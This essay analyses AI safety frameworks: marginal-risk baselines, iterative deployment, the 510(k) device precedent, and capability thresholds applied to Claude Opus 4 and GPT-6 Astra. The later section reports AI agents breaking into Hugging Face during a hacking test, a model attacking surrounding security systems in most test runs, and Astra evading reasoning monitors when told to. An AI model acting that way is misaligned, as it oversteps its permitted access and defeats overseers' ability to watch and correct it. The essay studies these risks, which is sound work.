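Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model must get every one of them right. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰. At 95% per step, it finishes about 8% of the time. At 99%, it finishes about 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, it finishes about 95% of the time. A gain of less than five percentage points on single-step tests can therefore turn a tool that almost always fails at the whole task into one that almost always completes it.

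Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, so the arithmetic overstates how often they fail, but it helps explain what happened in the winter of 2025–26. A programmer who has to check every line saves little time by using an agent. Handing over the work makes sense once the agent is reliable enough that checking takes less time than doing it, and many programmers may reach that point within a few months of each other. Exploiting a software flaw also takes several steps that must all succeed, which may be why the success rates Anthropic measured changed so abruptly.

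Competition can have a similar effect. Chess programs have gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A grandmaster rated 250 points above a program should score about 81% against it. Ten years later, the program is 250 points ahead and the grandmaster should score about 19%. The program improved at a constant rate, but the usual winner changed near the middle of the decade.

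*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right receives no credit, but if researchers give credit for each digit, the same models improve smoothly. The smoother trend helps forecast the next model's abilities, but all-or-nothing scoring is still the accurate measure for anyone who needs the whole sum to be right.

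Sudden changes in particular tasks can add up to a gradual change overall. Some tasks need 90% reliability and others need 99.99%, and employers differ in how many errors they will tolerate, so AI may take over work one piece at a time for years. But a danger that depends on a single ability could still appear suddenly.

### The case for learning from each release

OpenAI made the best-known argument that gradual progress is good for safety in a March 2025 post that recast AGI as one point in a series. The post recommended iterative deployment, which means releasing each model and learning from its use. OpenAI wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because it teaches developers about safety and misuse and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI also argued that this approach gets the benefits to people sooner.

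This is sensible, because laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will do, and only real use exposed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The post also cautioned that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI would consider limiting it to trusted users, or releasing technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself. An earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

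The argument holds only if the next model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. Robert Trager, a co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes. He doubted that every OpenAI system would differ so little from the one before. In September 2026, Pachocki described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

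An incremental approach also needs enough time between releases to learn from each model. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages. At its average pace in 2026, it would release seven or eight flagship models in the same period. Smaller steps make each model more like the last, but if they come faster, researchers may still be studying one model's problems when the model two releases later goes on sale.

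In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a staff member's reply titled *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It objected to the inference that continuous progress is manageable. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend expected from past data, and such a trend can still be extremely fast. In the original post, OpenAI expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years.

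MIRI's second objection is harder to answer. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help align superintelligence, meaning make it act as people intend. That plan works only if models become able to solve this problem before they become able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to do either, or how far apart the two thresholds are, and each small gain in capability brings models closer to both.

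Society may also fail to use the time it gets. *Obsolete* credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with alerting the world to AI, but argues that the public now shrugs off incremental improvements, as it did with GPT-5, and that iterative deployment may therefore be intrinsically flawed as a safety strategy.

OpenAI's leadership has become more worried. Pachocki still wants researchers to develop alignment methods alongside more capable models, but he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards.

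### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered reassurance that does not depend on capability rising slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products and from adopting them, and argue that the later stages have their own speed limits. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to adapt, and favour policies that make society more resilient over policies built around a sudden arrival of superintelligence.

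Segreto expects very rapid releases but agrees that adoption will lag behind capability by years, because organisations need data access, permissions and trust before they can use a new model. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in early 2026 suggests that the lag can be short for software, where a programmer can install a new agent in an afternoon. Hospitals and courts are likely to be slower.

The argument is weaker for harms that do not require wide adoption. A few attackers can start writing exploits with a new model as soon as they have access to it, while thousands of organisations have to find, test and install fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect tools that find software flaws to favour defenders. They may be right in the long run, since a company can scan its own code before publishing it, but in the short run the advantage depends on who gets the tools first. Epoch AI concluded that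 wide access to abilities like those of Mythos Preview would force defenders to patch flaws much faster. Anthropic's restricted release gave some defenders a head start.

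## Judging each model against the last one: marginal risk and the medical-device precedent

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 partly because its writing was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. AI companies have since written similar comparisons into their safety frameworks, the published policies that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Older industries usually start from the total risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they estimate how likely and how severe a harm is before any safeguards, and then how much risk remains afterwards. AI companies increasingly ask instead how much risk a model adds, which depends on the baseline they compare it with.

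### One model, four baselines

In an invented example, criminals carry out a certain kind of serious cyberattack 8 times a year without modern AI, and 10 times a year with the best models of 2023. A company then releases twelve models, each of which raises the number by 10% over the last. Its rule allows it to sell a new model if the increase over the previous one is no more than 15%. All twelve pass, and the number reaches 10 × 1.1¹² = 31.4 attacks a year, about 3.1 times the 2023 level. Meanwhile, a competitor has released a model that would enable 30 attacks a year.

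| Baseline for the twelfth model | Attacks a year at the baseline | Increase | Within 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 8 | 292% | No |
| Models of 2023 | 10 | 214% | No |
| The company's previous model | 28.5 | 10% | Yes |
| A competitor's model | 30 | 5% | Yes |

If the company had measured from 2023, its second release would have failed the company's own test, because it was 21% above the starting level. The company would also have failed if it had combined its first two steps into one release, so the rule rewards smaller steps even when they reach the same level.

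Equal percentage increases can also add different amounts of risk. The first model adds one attack a year and the twelfth adds nearly three, but both count as a 10% increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

In the terms of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, the first two baselines in the table are "pre-AI", and the competitor's model, the riskiest already available, is "post-AI". Chen and Alaga found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used, and they recommend that developers do so and disclose more about what drives the risk. They also want developers to be prepared to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which is a much bigger request because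 no single company controls that risk.

Microsoft's framework considers what a model adds to "currently available" tools, including models that anyone can download. The word "currently" makes the baseline move, because that set of tools grows every month. Meta's framework counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would qualify, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

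The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents the dispute from the companies' side; the Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline does account for them, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up although no single one exceeds the threshold.

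### Using a competitor as the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, reviewed the frameworks and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. These six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose framework mentions only "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

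Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version made the exception much broader. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because the added risk "attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

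OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. The company could reduce its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would announce the change, share information to support it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

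A company using either clause has to know how capable the other model is, how good its safeguards are and whether total risk would stay level. Companies find the first of these hard to judge even for their own models, and competitors keep some safeguards secret. Whether total risk would stay level depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

- Bad actors already know about the competitor's risky model.
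- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, since models have different strengths. Accidents are a clearer case, because if one model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second such model reaches more patients and does more harm, regardless of what the first one does. Loss of control is worse still. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, and escaped models might also help each other.

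Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which such clauses could erode safety standards even if every assessment were accurate. In a race to the bottom, one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. In the "boiling frog" scenario, each company reduces its safeguards in small steps that look reasonable by themselves, and nobody monitors the total reduction.

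OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's offers some protection. If every company started with equally strong safeguards and made and kept that promise, none could be the first to weaken them, because each may do so only when another company's are already weaker. But if even one company makes no such promise, it can weaken its safeguards, and the others can then reduce theirs to just above its level.

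### What remains of the clauses in 2026

Anthropic removed its clause in February 2026, when it rewrote its framework around the same concern. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, explains that the old policy promised to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models to acceptable levels regardless of what others did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations unilaterally.

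Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how Anthropic reversed its default for future safeguards. It used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken the safeguards already in place.

Anthropic now has a procedure for using the marginal argument. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively low, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can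 appoint directors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

One of the policy's thresholds still uses a fixed baseline. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the threshold depends on whether a model could replace rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This comparison therefore captures the total improvement since 2023, even if each model is only slightly better than the last.

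Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. They came to see it more favourably, partly because the old clause gave the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. That incentive remains because Anthropic still writes the analysis, but the directors and trustees must now endorse that analysis. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

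The "Marginal risk" clause, Section 4.3 of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, was still in force in early September 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and on September 1 it used the framework to classify its model Astra, as *Path to Astra* describes. But the clause may not last, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was on the way.

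### The case for marginal risk and Krueger's objection

Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they happen, but researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) similarly argue for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, because the correct answers needed to score either one are often missing, late or expensive.

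This is a good reason to measure differences, but it does not favour a moving baseline. The change since 2023 is also a difference, and the volunteers with the search engine provide a way to estimate it.

The other defence is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company counts the risk it expects from its competitors' future models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

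The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a standard when other people's lives are at stake. If a virus laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, its conduct would not be acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. Krueger also points out that a company can reduce the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

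Krueger first reasoned that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total, which would still be far too high if the total was a risk of human extinction. A reader answered with a deliberately simple model. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, the first such AI decides the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The probability of disaster with *n* developers is then

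P(*n*) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

This gives 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.28% for three. The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

Krueger accepted that the original estimate was too simple, but the calculation strengthens the objection. Each of the three companies can correctly say that its absence would reduce the total risk of 89.28 points by only 2.88 points. These reductions add up to 8.64 points, so if each company is responsible only for its own marginal risk, no company is responsible for the remaining 80.64 points.

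Some courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who developed cancer after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet in some jurisdictions all five operators would be liable.

Another reader told Krueger that people who work at AI companies do not rely on this argument, because they believe their work improves the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that the criticism was aimed at the use of marginal risk as an official standard, not at anyone's reasons for working on AI. If these employees are right, their company's marginal risk is negative, but they need evidence for that. Anthropic's required analysis of the benefits of continuing is one place to present it.

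### Risk that accumulates without a decisive event

These calculations treat risk as the chance of one identifiable disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential). In the standard example, a superintelligent AI pursues a harmful goal and people cannot stop it.

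Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes another route to collapse, in which AI spreads false information, helps criminals attack computer systems, enables mass surveillance and displaces workers. None of these would end civilisation by itself, but together they weaken markets, governments and people's trust in each other. Eventually a moderate shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off failures that spread from one system to the next until recovery is impossible.

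On this account, the damage from one more disruption depends on how many came before it. Showing that a model does no more harm than the last one therefore doesn't show that society can absorb the same harm again. Kasirzadeh defends the hypothesis through systems analysis and does not try to calculate how much disruption would be too much, so nobody can use it to estimate how close the danger is.

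Safety frameworks are likely to miss such a process whichever baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum describes these frameworks as especially valuable for harms that are severe, large in scale and possibly instantaneous or irreversible. A slow loss of trust in elections would not look like such a harm until very late.

### Medical devices and the 510(k) chain

Since 1976, the United States has judged many medical devices against their predecessors. A law passed that year required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review devices before sale. Makers of the riskiest new devices have to show that the devices are safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Under section 510(k) of the federal drug and device law, however, a maker can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself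 have qualified by its resemblance to an older device, and the chain of comparisons can go back to products sold before 1976, which had never gone through such a review.

In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one of these chains in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They started with the ASR XL, a hip replacement from the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup, and followed the claims of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The ASR XL had reached American patients without a clinical trial, and the earlier devices in the chain included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because of their high failure rates.

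DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. British registry data showed that around 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. British guidance at the time accepted a rate of 10% over ten years.

The history of surgical mesh shows that a chain of predicates can continue after an early device in it has failed. The FDA cleared ProteGen, a mesh sling for urinary incontinence, in 1996, and its maker, Boston Scientific, recalled it in 1999 after reports of complications. A recall by the maker does not disqualify a device as a predicate. Before the recall, the FDA had cleared another sling by comparison with ProteGen, and later slings used that one as a predicate.

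In 2017 Carl Heneghan and colleagues studied 61 mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which organs drop from their normal position. They found that the FDA had cleared the devices on the basis of a few earlier products, without clinical trial evidence. The first randomised trials appeared a median of five years after clearance. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval for prolapse mesh implanted through the vagina. In 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling this mesh because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

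These notorious cases show that a device can pass every comparison without anybody checking whether it is safe. They do not show that most 510(k) devices are dangerous. A study of 113 recalls for the most serious hazards between 2005 and 2009 found that 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k), but far more devices take that route than go through full approval, so the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous a typical one is. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that a test of equivalence generally could not establish safety and recommended replacing the system, but the FDA kept it.

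The FDA has a partial remedy for changes made after clearance. A manufacturer can make minor changes without a new application, but FDA guidance tells it to compare the altered device with the version the agency last cleared, not the version before the latest change. Small changes therefore add up until they require a new review.

A 15% allowance measured this way would require a review of the second of the twelve AI models, which is 21% above the starting level. If that model passed, it would become the new baseline and the fourth would need the next review, making six reviews over the twelve releases. This would not limit the total increase, since each review resets the baseline, but the reviewers would have six chances to examine the total risk. If they asked only whether each model resembled the one they last approved, they would repeat the mistake made with the hips.

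Anthropic's 2026 policy has a similar trigger. Besides its regular risk reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Several small upgrades can together meet that condition. The regular reports must also assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, which a 510(k) comparison does not do.

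### A moving baseline that improves safety

The European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new rail system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If *r*ₙ is the risk of the *n*th system, the rule requires *r*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *r*ₙ, whereas the AI company in the example allowed *r*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 1.15*r*ₙ. Under GAMAB, no number of steps can raise the risk above its starting level, and each improvement in safety becomes the minimum standard for the next system.

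On paper, 510(k) similarly requires a new device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, but the comparison works differently in practice. Railways can use accident records to estimate the risk of a whole system, and they compare it with the current state of the art. Device makers choose their own predicates, which can be decades old, and often support their claims with laboratory tests and design comparisons that cannot show how an implant will perform after five years in a patient.

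GAMAB would be a demanding standard for AI. If a new model is more capable of harm than the last, its safeguards have to improve enough to offset the increase. A new train usually replaces an old one, but a new model can add to the risk from older models that remain in use.

Anthropic's commitments about competitors with better protections are the nearest equivalent to GAMAB in a safety framework. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. If all competitors with models able to automate AI research can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay its own such models until its protections are at least as good. These commitments can only raise standards, but they compare safeguards, whereas GAMAB compares risk. A company could match a competitor's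 safeguards and still create more danger if its model were more capable.

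## Models close to a danger threshold: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

A company can set a capability threshold in its safety framework and check every new model against it, instead of comparing each model with the last. The threshold stays fixed as models improve, but someone still has to decide whether a particular model has reached it. Anthropic faced that decision with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

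### How a capability threshold works

A company first works out how a model could contribute to a disaster and which ability it would need to do so. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold described a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Nobody can test that ability directly, because doing so would require a weapons project. Companies instead use easier substitute tasks, so that models start passing these tasks before becoming dangerous. On one set of virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as grounds for ruling the ability out, a score above 80% as a sign that the model had it, and a score in between as a reason for more testing.

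Once a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for each danger. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, in which outsiders have no vote.

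It is less clear why a company sets its threshold at one level of ability and not slightly higher. Aviation regulators start from an acceptable level of risk. In the United States, a failure that prevents a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that AI companies also decide how much risk they will accept and use that figure to help set their capability thresholds. It recommends that they still rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Few companies have decided how much risk they will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company got less than 25% for defining the risk it would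 tolerate.

### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called such promises "if-then commitments". If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, then the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. These commitments appeal to people who disagree about when the danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, because they can agree on the same rule today and most of the burden falls on a company only if the ability appears.

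At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

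Stelling and colleagues gave companies overall scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark was demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. Many of the promises were too loose for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies often wrote in their frameworks that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, without making clear who would make the final decision.

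### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. The second condition put the burden of proof on the developer, so a model whose status was uncertain got the stronger safeguards.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold not to need the next set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). But it had improved on some of the stand-in tasks, and Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next top model whether or not that model needed it. Claude Opus 4, released that May, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not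 come near the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections but could not rule it out. Testing takes longer as models approach a threshold because the easy tests are no longer conclusive, so the company is least certain when it has to decide. Defaulting to ASL-3 let Anthropic release the model without waiting for an answer.

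The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that read users' requests and the model's replies and block a narrow range of help with weapons. They targeted long, step-by-step assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's defences. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, these limits would slow a theft and give the company time to notice it.

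Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. It offered exemptions to vetted organisations. In July 2026, Anthropic was still applying ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 5. It treated Opus 5 as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which was by then called CB-1.

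OpenAI took a similar approach. A model meets its High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold.

### A trial that ended just under the line

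Applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 did not settle whether that model or its successors had reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. One of Anthropic's tests for this was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Experts with PhD-level training had to write a detailed laboratory plan for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some could use the model and the others, the control group, had only the internet. The uplift is then

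uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score of the control group

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said that an uplift above 2 would be an important signal, as would an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in the plans written with the model. A critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin the whole plan. The table gives the results from Anthropic's system cards (safety reports) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

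| Model | Score with the model | Uplift | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | not given | 6.6 |

The trial could not measure finely enough to distinguish an uplift of 1.97, a narrow pass, from an uplift of 2. The control group's average must have been about 0.668 ÷ 1.97 = 0.339, and an average of 0.334 would have made the uplift 2. One participant having a bad week could account for that difference.

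Such trials are usually small, because few people have the expertise. A related Anthropic trial on creative biology split twenty PhDs into two groups. Suppose that the virus trial also had ten people in each group, and that individual scores typically varied by 0.15 around the average. The 95% range for an uplift of 1.97 would then run from about 1.4 to 2.6. That would be good evidence that the model helped experts a lot, but almost no evidence about whether the true uplift was above or below 2. It also could not show that Opus 4.5 gave more uplift than Opus 4, especially because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial.

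The lower score for Opus 4.6 is just as hard to interpret, because participants using it had three days, one fewer than those using Opus 4.5, whose score Anthropic now gave as 0.61. Opus 4.6 did better on six computational biology tasks, passing the lower limit on all of them, while Opus 4.5 had passed it on three. In the creative biology trial, people with access to a model scored about twice as high as the control group, with no significant difference between the two models. This did not meet Anthropic's criteria for a signal, which also required some participants to succeed completely. The graders found no plan that was likely to work.

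Anthropic also changed the signal for Opus 4.6, lowering the limit on critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It said the new figure better reflected how hard it is to carry out a complex plan in a real laboratory. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, plans written with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have triggered the old signal but not the new one.

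The new limit is easier to defend scientifically, since a plan with four ruinous mistakes is of little use, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it might revise the old limit. But Anthropic wanted to release the models and also chose when to move the limit, and it did so when its models were getting close to the old one. Such a change would be easier to trust if an outside body had to approve it.

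Anthropic was more cautious about another test, a set of questions on creative biology. It said that comparing a model's score with those of earlier models could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which "gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds", so it declined to treat the test as strong evidence that a model was below the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and could not be trusted to give the right answer for Opus 5.

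### GPT-6 Astra and hacking

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had rated no previous model above High. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for borderline cases.

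OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. As with Opus 4, OpenAI took precautions before making a final classification. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

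OpenAI was also dealing with a separate incident, in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Because the incident and the threshold both contributed to the delay, it is hard to say how much of it the threshold alone would have caused.

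On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Working with experts, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Working attacks on real software demonstrate the ability itself, so they are much stronger evidence than the virus trial could provide with written laboratory plans, which are only a proxy.

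OpenAI released the model two days later. A threshold of this kind triggers extra safeguards but does not forbid release, so the outcome depended on whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but the figure shows why OpenAI added other layers, such as classifiers and tighter limits on accounts it considered risky.

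OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without being told to. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with safeguards switched off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But the newer model was harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to.

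Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed judging such cases by expected harm, which makes explicit how much depends on who can use a model. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success and cause $5 million of damage each time they succeed. The expected harm is $100 million. If a publicly available model raises this to 1,500 attempts and a 3% chance, the expected harm becomes $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. If restricted access cut the added harm to a tenth, a model with the same abilities would add $12.5 million. Real figures are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their estimates for hacking as illustrative, and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold.

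Anthropic had no equivalent threshold. Its earlier policy mentioned hacking but said that the right threshold was not yet clear, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Two months later the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release, though no threshold required it to. OpenAI released Astra even though the model had passed the company's highest threshold. The written threshold was useful because OpenAI had to say publicly that Astra had crossed it and explain why release was still acceptable.

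OpenAI still made the judgement itself, using its own evidence, so it mattered more who inside the company was checking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

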